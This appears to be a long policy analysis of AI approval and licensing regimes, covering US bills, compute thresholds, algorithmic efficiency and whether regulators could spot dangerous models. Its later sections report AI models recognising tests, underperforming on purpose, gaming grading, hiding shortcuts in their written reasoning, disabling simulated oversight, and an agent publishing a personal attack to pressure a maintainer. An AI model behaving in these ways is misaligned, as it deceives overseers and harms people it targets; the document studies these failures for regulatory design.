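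China's rule shows that a government can make AI companies wait for permission without halting the industry. It is weaker evidence that government approval can prevent extinction, because checking a chatbot's answers is much easier than finding out whether an agent might one day resist its operators. China could add tests for dangerous capabilities to its approval procedure, but a rule that applies only to public services would still miss a model that escaped from a laboratory.

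### Voluntary measures in the United States

The Trump administration has relied on cooperation from developers. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, invites them to submit frontier models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release. The law firm King & Spalding emphasises in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that the arrangement is voluntary. A company can decline the tests, and it can release a model regardless of the results.

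The administration added a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. The title is misleading because the administration now calls all AI "super intelligence". Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check against. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

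Leading AI companies have proposed that the industry set up a body to oversee safety standards, according to King & Spalding. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has discussed the model with the industry. Federal law generally requires stockbrokers to belong to the authority to trade with the public. Congress could give an AI body the same power by barring non-members from releasing models. Without such a law, a company could leave whenever the body refused a request.

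### Bills that require testing

Hawley and Blumenthal moved away from licensing after 2023. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938) would make developers of the most advanced systems join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over their code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the department could not reject a system because of its test results, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model even if it had deceived its testers and tried to disable its own off-switch. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

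The bill would mainly produce information. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. It would also have to develop options for controlling superintelligence, which could extend to nationalisation. The bill makes most sense as a first step for legislators who want evidence before they decide on an approval rule, but it would do little to stop a dangerous model in the meantime.

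Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, proposed a narrower check in July 2026. His *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061) would require companies to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The agency would then offer guidance, which the company could ignore. King & Spalding note that the bill doesn't specify what happens if the tests take longer than 21 days. The bill forbids only withholding access, so the company could presumably release the model anyway.

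Warner's bill would set a minimum fine of $100,000 a day and give a company seven days to fix a violation before the government could act. A full year at the minimum would cost $36.5 million, much less than the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to build a leading model. A judge could impose a larger fine, but a company in a close race might be willing to pay the minimum to skip the test.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency brake

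In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), under which the government would license auditors instead of models. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the bill as part of the most serious bipartisan effort so far. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, who would report at least every six months on whether the company was controlling its catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the secretary of commerce, who could order the company to suspend development, internal use or release.

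That power covers earlier stages than either Senate bill does. Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison. But the bill is fail-open, because a company may train and release models until the secretary acts. If the company contests an order, the secretary has to show that the evidence supports it, whereas in drug approval the company bears the burden of proof. The bill also requires the risk to be present or impending, which could be hard to show for a system that looked harmless until it was too late.

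The orders lapse if officials are slow. Suppose the secretary issues a first, provisional order on 1 March, and the developer asks for a hearing on 11 March. The secretary must decide the case by 10 April. The provisional order expires on 15 April, and only a final order issued before then can replace it. If the decision comes a week late, on 17 April, the developer may continue, and the secretary can issue another provisional order only if it is based on materially different facts. A final order also lapses after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding and renews it.

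The audits depend on officials too. Companies would not have to hire an auditor until at least a year after the Commerce Department first licensed one that could take on a client, so if the department never licensed any, they would never have to. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but if the secretary failed to act, no other federal official could restrict the model on those grounds.

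### The Sanders–Casar ban

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar summarise their bill to pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Associated Press story by Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The bill is the only American measure here with a fail-safe default, because the pause would continue if the agency never opened.

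For superintelligence itself, the bill amounts to an approval requirement under which the government never grants approval, however good the applicant's evidence. The regulator would not have to decide whether a superintelligence is safe, which nobody currently knows how to do. Companies would also have no reason to mislead the regulator about safety, although they would gain a reason to argue that their system isn't a superintelligence.

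The sponsors' definition is broad enough for them to make that argument. It covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which is a lower bar than surpassing the best humans at nearly everything. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A strict regulator might conclude that some models already on sale meet the first criterion.

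Sanders told the Associated Press that a system smarter than people could act independently of human control, and that "it doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'". Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, who called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. The bill's penalties would include up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which Sanders and Casar compare to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

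Vermeer's objection to a shutdown, that it sacrifices large benefits to avoid an uncertain danger, applies even more to a permanent ban. A company refused approval under drug law can return with better evidence, but under this bill only a new act of Congress could lift the ban. Supporters would reply that Congress can repeal the ban if researchers learn to control such systems, whereas extinction is irreversible. That reply is convincing if the danger is anywhere near as high as Scholz thinks. It is less convincing to someone who puts the risk at one in a million, and it doesn't address the possibility that another country builds the system anyway. To deal with foreign competition, the sponsors would make international agreements and export controls official American policy.

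### How the American measures compare

| Measure | Stage covered | Who decides | Can the government block release? | If review is late | Penalty | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before release | The company | No | Release goes ahead | None | Fail-open |
| White House accord | Companies' internal controls | The company, with an outside auditor | No | Release goes ahead | None in law | Fail-open |
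| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Testing and release | The company, once it takes part in testing | Only if the company won't take part | Release goes ahead | At least $1 million a day | Fail-open |
| Warner's S.5061 | 21 days before release | The company, after giving the NSA access | No, but it can fine a company that withholds access | Release presumably goes ahead | At least $100,000 a day | Fail-open |
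| FRONTIER Act | Development, internal use and release | The secretary of commerce | Yes, by emergency order | The activity continues, or the order lapses | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison | Fail-open |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Development and deployment | The new agency; Congress for superintelligence | Yes | The model waits | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Fail-safe |

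Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. Senators from both parties had been negotiating a broader one. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in mid-September on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. This power would still be fail-open if models could go ahead until the government blocked them. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that the negotiators would introduce a bill before the November elections.

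Warner also tried to get a separate bill through the Senate that would create an AI Safety Board and has a 45-day period, compared with 21 days in S.5061. A Republican objection blocked it on 29 September, the day of the White House accord. Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

The Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress in which it was introduced. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) presents it as a proposal from leading progressives, who are only one part of the Democratic Party. The Democrats won the November midterms, but the bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce it, and even a more supportive Congress would need either Trump's signature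 or enough votes to override his veto. Trump has so far resisted calls for more oversight.

### Would licensing entrench the largest companies?

When the head of a leading AI company asks the government to license AI companies, people may reasonably suspect a motive other than safety. Established firms in many industries have welcomed rules that they can afford and newcomers can't. A safety case costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, and a large developer can keep a permanent staff of lawyers and testers. If the regulator approves today's leaders and then slows down, the leaders can keep selling while their challengers wait for approval. A ban on publishing dangerous weights would also hurt the many small firms that build on open-weight models.

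Belfield answers that frontier training is already out of reach for almost everyone. If each run costs billions of dollars, no start-up or university can afford one, and a compute threshold would exempt smaller runs. The rules would then bind perhaps five to ten of the world's biggest companies. If approval cost $20 million, it would ruin a firm with a $10 million project but add only 2% to the cost of a billion-dollar training run.

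This is a good answer as long as dangerous models stay expensive. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or ways to spread training across many sites, would weaken the case for the whole approach. If costs fell far enough for small companies to build dangerous models, the government would have to license those companies too or leave them unexamined. Licensing them would protect the incumbents much more.

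A government could also soften the effect by charging large applicants more and small ones less, carrying out some of the tests itself, or making the leaders' approvals expire so that they have to requalify under the same standard as newcomers. Another option is to keep the industry out of the regulator's decisions. Warner's S.5061, however, would put experts affiliated with AI developers on the board that designs the government's evaluations, subject to a conflict-of-interest policy. These experts know the technology better than almost anyone else, but they could favour tests that their own employers' models pass.

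A lenient licensing rule helps incumbents by keeping competitors out without stopping their own next model. A rule under which nobody can get approval, as might happen with an honest regulator today, would hurt the leading companies most, since they are the ones with a next frontier model to build. They therefore have a reason to support licensing in general and then lobby for an easy test. Suspicion about their motives is a better argument for watching how the standard is written than for having no standard.

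Protecting small companies can also leave a gap in the rules. The FRONTIER Act reserves its independent assessments for developers that, over three years, have earned more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Some lighter duties, such as publishing a safety framework and hiring a third party to check compliance with it, apply only above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. A laboratory that raised $20 billion from investors, sold nothing and worked only on superintelligence would escape both sets of duties. Like every frontier developer, it would still have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the secretary of commerce could issue an emergency order against it. But it would have no auditor inside to give a warning before an incident. Congress could close this gap without burdening small firms by applying the duties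 to any developer with high spending, whatever its revenue.

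## Which AI systems would need approval

Most proposals base the licensing threshold on compute or capability, because a company's revenue is a poor guide to what its models can do. A dangerous model below the threshold needs no licence, however strict the regulator is.

### Counting compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. It needs two numbers: how many parameters the model has (mostly its weights) and how many tokens, which are words or parts of words, it will learn from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the algorithm works out how to correct the weights. So:

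training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with a trillion parameters that learns from 20 trillion tokens takes

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Many models now use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count toward the total computation. Post-training adds to that total. A regulator can also check the figure against the hardware used. For example, 50,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 69 days to finish this run.

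The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft, but doesn't need permission to release it. In the U.S. Senate, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill S.2938 would require developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP to join the government's testing programme before deployment.

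The example model is well above the European threshold but only just above the American one. If its developer trained it on 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, the total would fall to 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. S.2938 would then not apply to the developer, and the model would probably be almost as good.

### How a fixed line ages

The 10²⁶ threshold predates the bill. According to the Associated Press' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024), developers already had to report models above it to the American government in 2024 under a Biden order. Trump later revoked that order. Bengio and colleagues think the largest training runs have now passed the threshold.

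Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C FLOP today will take C/gᵗ FLOP after t years. With g = 3, the compute required falls 27-fold in three years.

Estimates of g vary widely. The newest, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is about 2.5× a year. It pools four estimates, but the main one concerns the compute needed to run models, so the result isn't a clean measure of training efficiency. For training, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers how quickly developers cut the compute needed to match an existing capability.

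The table applies these rates to the example model.

| Improvement per year (g) | Compute to match the model three years later | Time until it falls below the European line |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (Tadepalli) | 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.7 years |
| 3× (illustration) | 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.3 years |
| 10× (Epoch AI) | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.1 years |
| 60× (MIRI) | 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 7 months |

The spread is so wide partly because developers rarely publish their training compute, which leaves researchers with few models to compare. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that difference over a full year would imply a 244-million-fold improvement in efficiency.

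The formula probably exaggerates what a small project could do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to a few changes that help large training runs far more than small ones. It estimates a gain of about 3,360-fold at large scale over roughly a decade, but perhaps only 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP. The bottom row of the table is therefore not a forecast that people will soon train frontier models on a desktop computer. However, these results come from small experiments, which the researchers extrapolated a long way to the scale of modern models.

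Even at a single point in time, the same compute threshold can correspond to very different levels of capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for a given capability. In the extreme case, a company that stayed just under 10²⁶ FLOP could match a rival that used 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Training also gets cheaper because chips improve. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.49× a year since 2023. If that continues and training efficiency improves 2.5× a year, matching the result of a $1 billion training run would cost about $19 million in three years. If efficiency improves 10× a year, it would cost about $300,000. If the approval threshold has to fall as dangerous capabilities become cheaper to train, this weakens Belfield's assurance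 that approval rules would bind only a handful of very large companies.

The compute used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year, so a fixed compute threshold would keep covering the newest and strongest models. But it would exempt models that use less compute to match what the leading models could do a few years earlier. This is a serious gap for misuse, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous after a better model comes out. The gap matters less at first for superintelligence, which would probably appear at the frontier. But if governments halted frontier training for decades, others might eventually reach superintelligence with compute below the threshold.

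The rate of improvement may also change. Tadepalli simulates AI doing more and more of the research that improves AI, and in 49% of the simulations progress keeps accelerating even without more chips or human researchers. He warns that 49% is not the probability that this will happen. If it did happen, a threshold that officials reviewed once a year could be badly out of date by the next review.

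### The falling cost of using a model

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This is easy to confuse with training efficiency, but the cost of running a model also depends on chip prices and on how much profit companies take. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

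The fall is fastest just after a capability appears, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to about fivefold a year two years later. One suggested explanation is that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

This finding shows how quickly a capability spreads once some model has it. Suppose an attacker's budget covers one long attempt at a task. If the price falls 13-fold in a year, the same budget will then cover 13 attempts, or one attempt 13 times as long. This matters most for misuse, and it makes the original decision to release a model more important. The finding doesn't give a value for g or show that anyone can train a dangerous model below the line.

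### Drawing the line by capability

A law could instead require approval for any system that can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen. Such a rule wouldn't become outdated in the same way, because it would cover any model with that ability, regardless of size.

If a licence to train depends on what the finished model can do, the developer can't know whether it needs the licence until it has finished training. A capability threshold can work for approving release, but it comes too late for approving training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that discovering the danger afterwards is a problem because other states could not verify that the developer had deleted every copy of the model. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

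A regulator can reduce this problem by testing partly trained models, as *Certified Safe* suggests, or by predicting the next model's abilities from the last one's. Neither gives certainty before training starts. A compute threshold does, but only about the size of the training run, not the danger of the model.

### Testing the Sanders–Casar definition

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence mainly as matching or exceeding human performance across a broad range of tasks. They don't specify which humans a system must match, on how many tasks or how reliably, and whether the models of late 2026 meet this criterion depends on those details.

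Evidence is mixed on whether the best AI models meet the threshold. Their results on PhD-level science questions and long software jobs suggest that they do. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI with broadly human-level abilities. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November test of six models, among them Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

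| Reading of the criterion | Do the best models of late 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|
| They match an average adult on many kinds of written test | Yes |
| They match a skilled professional on many self-contained tasks | Probably |
| They can do a skilled employee's whole job | Not in Epoch's test |
| They surpass the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks | No |

The sponsors presumably don't intend the broadest reading, which would require the new agency to supervise the destruction of products already on sale. But developers need to know which reading applies, because violators could go to prison. American courts can also strike down criminal laws that are too vague.

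The sponsors' alternative criterion is the ability to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to the danger they have in mind, but it has the worst circularity problem because nobody can safely test for that ability directly. A regulator would have to rely on partial signs, such as skill at hacking or persuasion.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, uses different wording. It describes a ban on systems that "surpass human intelligence", a higher bar than matching it, and on systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands". The second phrase might cover some current models, because models have already disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests. In the sponsors' summary of the bill, however, the agency would supervise the removal of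 such abilities.

S.2938 has a narrower definition that requires all three of these traits: long autonomous work towards broad goals, human-level performance across most domains or tasks, and a potential capacity for self-modification that could plausibly get around human control. This makes it less likely to cover an ordinary product. But a developer could avoid the definition by showing that its system lacked one of the three, and a system that never modified itself could still be very dangerous. These gaps matter little in S.2938 because the definition guides research and planning and doesn't trigger a ban.

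### Three hard cases

A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. If someone achieved the same ratio with the example model, training the copy would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds. The AI Act also counts the compute used to generate training data. Generating a trillion tokens with the large model would add about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because generation skips the correction step used in training, and the total would still be below the European threshold.

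The law could close this gap by counting the large model's training compute toward the copy's total. Distillation alone generally doesn't make the copy more capable than the original, so a regulator that has examined the original has some idea of what to expect. But the copy may lack the original's safeguards, and it can run on cheaper machines.

A model can also become more capable with no further training if its user gives it better tools or lets it work on a problem for longer, and training compute doesn't measure these gains. According to Epoch AI, the techniques behind the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, improved results on some tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. A model that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train might therefore perform like one that took 2 × 10²⁶ and still fall below the threshold in S.2938.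 Barnett notes that if reaching a dangerous level takes a great deal of running time, it may be possible only on large clusters that the authorities already monitor, though this becomes less likely as running costs fall.

Regulators could test each model with the best tools and ample running time, then test it again as tools improve. Requiring a new licence for every new tool would be impractical, since businesses connect models to software all the time.

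Open-weight models are harder still, because someone with no connection to the developer may make one dangerous. Retraining the example model on 100 million tokens would take 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/200,000 of its original training compute, and might be enough to remove its safeguards. European Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. Under S.2938, anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system takes on a developer's duties, but the bill doesn't define "substantially".

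Both American definitions of superintelligence include systems that someone could "easily" modify to meet them. Barnett similarly counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if people could modify it to become so. The regulator would therefore decide before release, when it can still refuse. It could test a model by trying to remove the safeguards itself, and a law could define an easy modification as one that takes, say, less than 1% of the original training compute. But once a model's weights are published, they stay public for good, and someone may invent a much better way to modify the model years after the regulator's test.

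### An adjustable line

The best response to these problems is to use both kinds of threshold and let the regulator adjust them. A compute threshold would determine who must apply before training, when refusing an application can still prevent a dangerous model from being built. Capability tests during and after training would determine what the developer may do next. The regulator could also require approval for a model below the compute threshold if it had evidence that the model was dangerous, which would cover distilled and modified models that the regulator knew about.

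The European system already has some of these features. The Commission can change the compute threshold and designate individual models below it, and a developer above it can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. S.2938 is much more rigid, because the secretary of energy can propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if a joint resolution approving it becomes law. The threshold itself is therefore fail-open, since if Congress does nothing, it stays at 10²⁶ operations while more capable models fall below it each year.

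A legislature could reverse that default by having the line fall automatically unless the regulator finds good reason to stop it. At Tadepalli's rate of 2.5× a year, a line that starts at 10²⁶ would fall to 6.4 × 10²⁴ after three years. At Epoch AI's rate of 10× a year, it would fall to 10²³, less compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Universities and small companies would then need approval for many harmless models, and the regulator would need a quick way to clear them to avoid a long queue.

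Adjustable rules also give officials a lot of discretion. An official could hold up a disliked company's harmless model by calling it in and then doing nothing, or raise the licensing threshold just before a favoured company's training run. Published criteria and a right to appeal would limit the first abuse. To limit the second, the law could let the regulator lower the threshold on its own but require a vote of the legislature to raise it. Developers would still lose some certainty, because a company that had planned a model to stay below the threshold might learn halfway through training that it needed a licence.

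## Whether a regulator could tell a safe system from a dangerous one

A threshold determines only which developers must apply for approval. The regulator must then judge each system, and the argument's second premise is that it can recognise a dangerous one in time. Under a fail-safe rule, the most serious mistake is approving a dangerous system that looks safe. How often a regulator would do this depends on what evidence developers can provide and whether a capable system could make that evidence misleading.

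### What a developer could submit

Capability tests measure what a model can do. For example, testers might ask it to break into a simulated company network, and give it good tools and many attempts so that they don't underestimate it. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) would require testing before release and compares it to crash tests for cars and stress tests for banks. Testers would put an agent under hostile conditions and check that people can still control it and that it stays within the limits set for its level of independence.

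Alignment audits test what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Testers invent a situation in which misbehaving would help the model reach its goal, and record what it does. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran such simulations on models from six developers. It also cites a real case in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular program for drawing graphs, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to force a change of mind.

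Large developers already compile much of this material. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, and includes tests by outsiders. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

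Test results alone don't tell a regulator whether to approve an AI system. *Certified Safe* identifies two obstacles for any approval scheme: writing a complete list of requirements a model must meet before release, and inventing a reliable experiment to test each one. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, add that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that many safety practices are still new. They recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, and writing more specific rules as regulators learn. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes. Broad principles avoid these problems but give an inexperienced regulator less to cite when it refuses a powerful company.

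A safety case is meant to connect test results to the regulator's decision. The developer has to state exactly what it claims about the system and how the evidence supports that claim, so that a reviewer can look for weak steps in the argument.

### One safety case taken apart

Google DeepMind published a safety case for using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, inside the company. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. A team of outsiders examined it for Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Simplified, the case runs as follows:

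- **Claim:** Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by scheming.
- **Argument:** To cause such harm, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and it would also need situational awareness, a basic grasp of its own circumstances, such as who is watching it. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
- **Evidence:** Published research and reasoning about threats support the first sentence of the argument. Tests on stand-in tasks support the second.

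If an AI system needs two particular features to be dangerous, it follows that a system lacking either one is not dangerous. A critic therefore has to show that a system could be dangerous without one of them, that the check for them was careless, or that nobody has defined what counts as dangerous.

The six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months on the case and found problems of all three sorts. They praised the case for its clarity and Google for publishing its tests. But Google never defined "severe harm", so they defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Google also didn't explain whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of its roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers couldn't establish whether the company had used the case to decide anything.

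The reviewers' main objection is that a single bad change can get past ordinary checks without anyone hiding it. Google had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers reply with two accidents. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

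CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold. Neither incident came close to causing extinction. Killing everyone would probably take a long campaign against people trying to stop it, and stealth would matter much more in that campaign than in a single bad update. The objection therefore weakens Google's claim about severe harm more than it would weaken a similar claim about extinction.

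The reviewers' other criticism, which matters more for extinction, is that developers are working to increase situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth because these make a model more useful, while the safety argument relies on the model lacking them. The reviewers want every safety case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it. A regulator could write this into the licence, so that permission ended automatically once a model passed a named test for these abilities.

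### "It can't" and "it wouldn't"

Google's safety case is an inability argument, which has a great advantage for a regulator because it holds whatever the model's goals are and even if its training went wrong. But the argument fails once models become capable enough. Suppose a model fails all 50 tasks in a test of stealth, its successor a year later passes 10, and the one after that passes 45. The developer can argue that the first model is unable to scheme effectively, but it can't argue this for the third, even with more testing.

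The developer could then argue that its defences, such as monitors and restricted access to computers, would stop the model from doing harm. It could still make this argument without knowing the model's goals, but the defences would have to outmatch the model's abilities, which gets harder with each new model.

Otherwise the developer has to argue that the model wouldn't cause harm even if it could. That argument has to cover every situation the model might face, including some that no tester can stage. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, warn that training can leave a model with undesirable goals that show only in new situations. The agent that learned to go to the coin's usual place would have passed every test that kept the coin in that place.

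An inability argument can also stop holding before test results show it, because a model might do badly on purpose. Google's report discusses this possibility in its assessment of biological and other weapons. Tests of situational awareness are meant to help, since a model that can't tell it is being tested has no reason to fake its results, but a model with enough awareness could fake those tests too. So testers can trust an inability argument less as a model gets closer to the dangerous level.

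### How models behave in tests

The International AI Safety Report 2026 warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use. Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus misbehaved less when it wrote that it might be in a test, according to *Models may behave worse when eval aware*. The least realistic scenarios may also have been the least tempting, so researchers also used steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, to make Claude mention tests less often. It then misbehaved more. Steering may have had other effects on the model, but the result suggests that ordinary tests make Claude look safer than it is.

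Google's Gemini models sometimes behave unethically even after reasoning clearly that a scenario is simulated or fictional. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that recognising a test makes Gemini act more safely in some cases and less safely in others, for example when it concludes that the test measures its skill at deception and that it should pass. Removing phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" from the scenario reduced sabotage.

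A regulator could therefore refuse a harmless model because it was role-playing a dangerous character during the test, or approve a dangerous model because it was role-playing a safe one. A fail-safe rule can tolerate refusing a harmless model. But if a few words in the instructions can change the result, the test is probably a poor guide to what the model would do outside it.

Testers can also read a model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), from Google DeepMind's alignment researchers, explains that this is useful because a model has to write down the important steps of sufficiently difficult reasoning, which would include the planning behind difficult schemes. People aren't guaranteed to understand what it writes, but models learn from human text and so tend to write in language we can follow.

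Training can spoil this evidence, as Google found when a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the training run. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

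Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them silently. If the 26% rise is an accurate measure, it took 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. A regulator who looked only for suspicious words would have thought the model was becoming more honest while its silent shortcuts quadrupled.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model's talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google studied a small run that was not part of any product, and the exact numbers may not apply to larger models. Dragan and Popa cite this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

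Other developers have had similar accidents. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* reports that three of Anthropic's models, Opus 4, Opus 4.6 and Mythos, learned to suppress honest but messy reasoning because of training errors. It also describes a study in which leading models could fake their written reasoning when told to. A regulator could respond by accepting a model's written reasoning as evidence only if the developer's training records show that the model was never penalized for that reasoning.

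### What error rate would be tolerable?

Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 applications, 20 of them for dangerous systems. It catches 90% of the dangerous systems and wrongly refuses 10% of the safe ones, so it approves 2 dangerous systems and refuses 98 safe ones. If the dangerous systems behave well when tested, so that the regulator catches only 30% of them, it approves 14 dangerous systems.

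| | No review | Review catches 90% | Review catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems approved | 20 | 2 | 14 |
| Safe systems refused | 0 | 98 | 98 |
| All systems approved | 1,000 | 884 | 896 |
| Share of approved systems that are dangerous | 1 in 50 | 1 in 442 | 1 in 64 |

With the weaker review, the regulator would refuse just as many safe systems as with the better one but provide little protection. It might not notice the difference, because it would refuse 104 applications instead of 116 and could not tell from those totals that its tests had stopped working.

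Two bad approvals in 1,000 might be acceptable if the worst result were a serious accident. But suppose that any dangerous system, once approved, would cause extinction. If the review has an independent 10% chance of missing each of the 20, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88%.

To keep the chance of extinction below 1% across 20 dangerous systems, the review could miss no more than about 1 in 2,000. If only one in ten approved dangerous systems would cause extinction, it could miss 1 in 200. The risk also depends on why the review makes mistakes. If a single flaw in the method made it catch either all 20 or none, a 10% miss rate would mean a 10% chance of extinction, instead of the 88% chance if its mistakes were independent.

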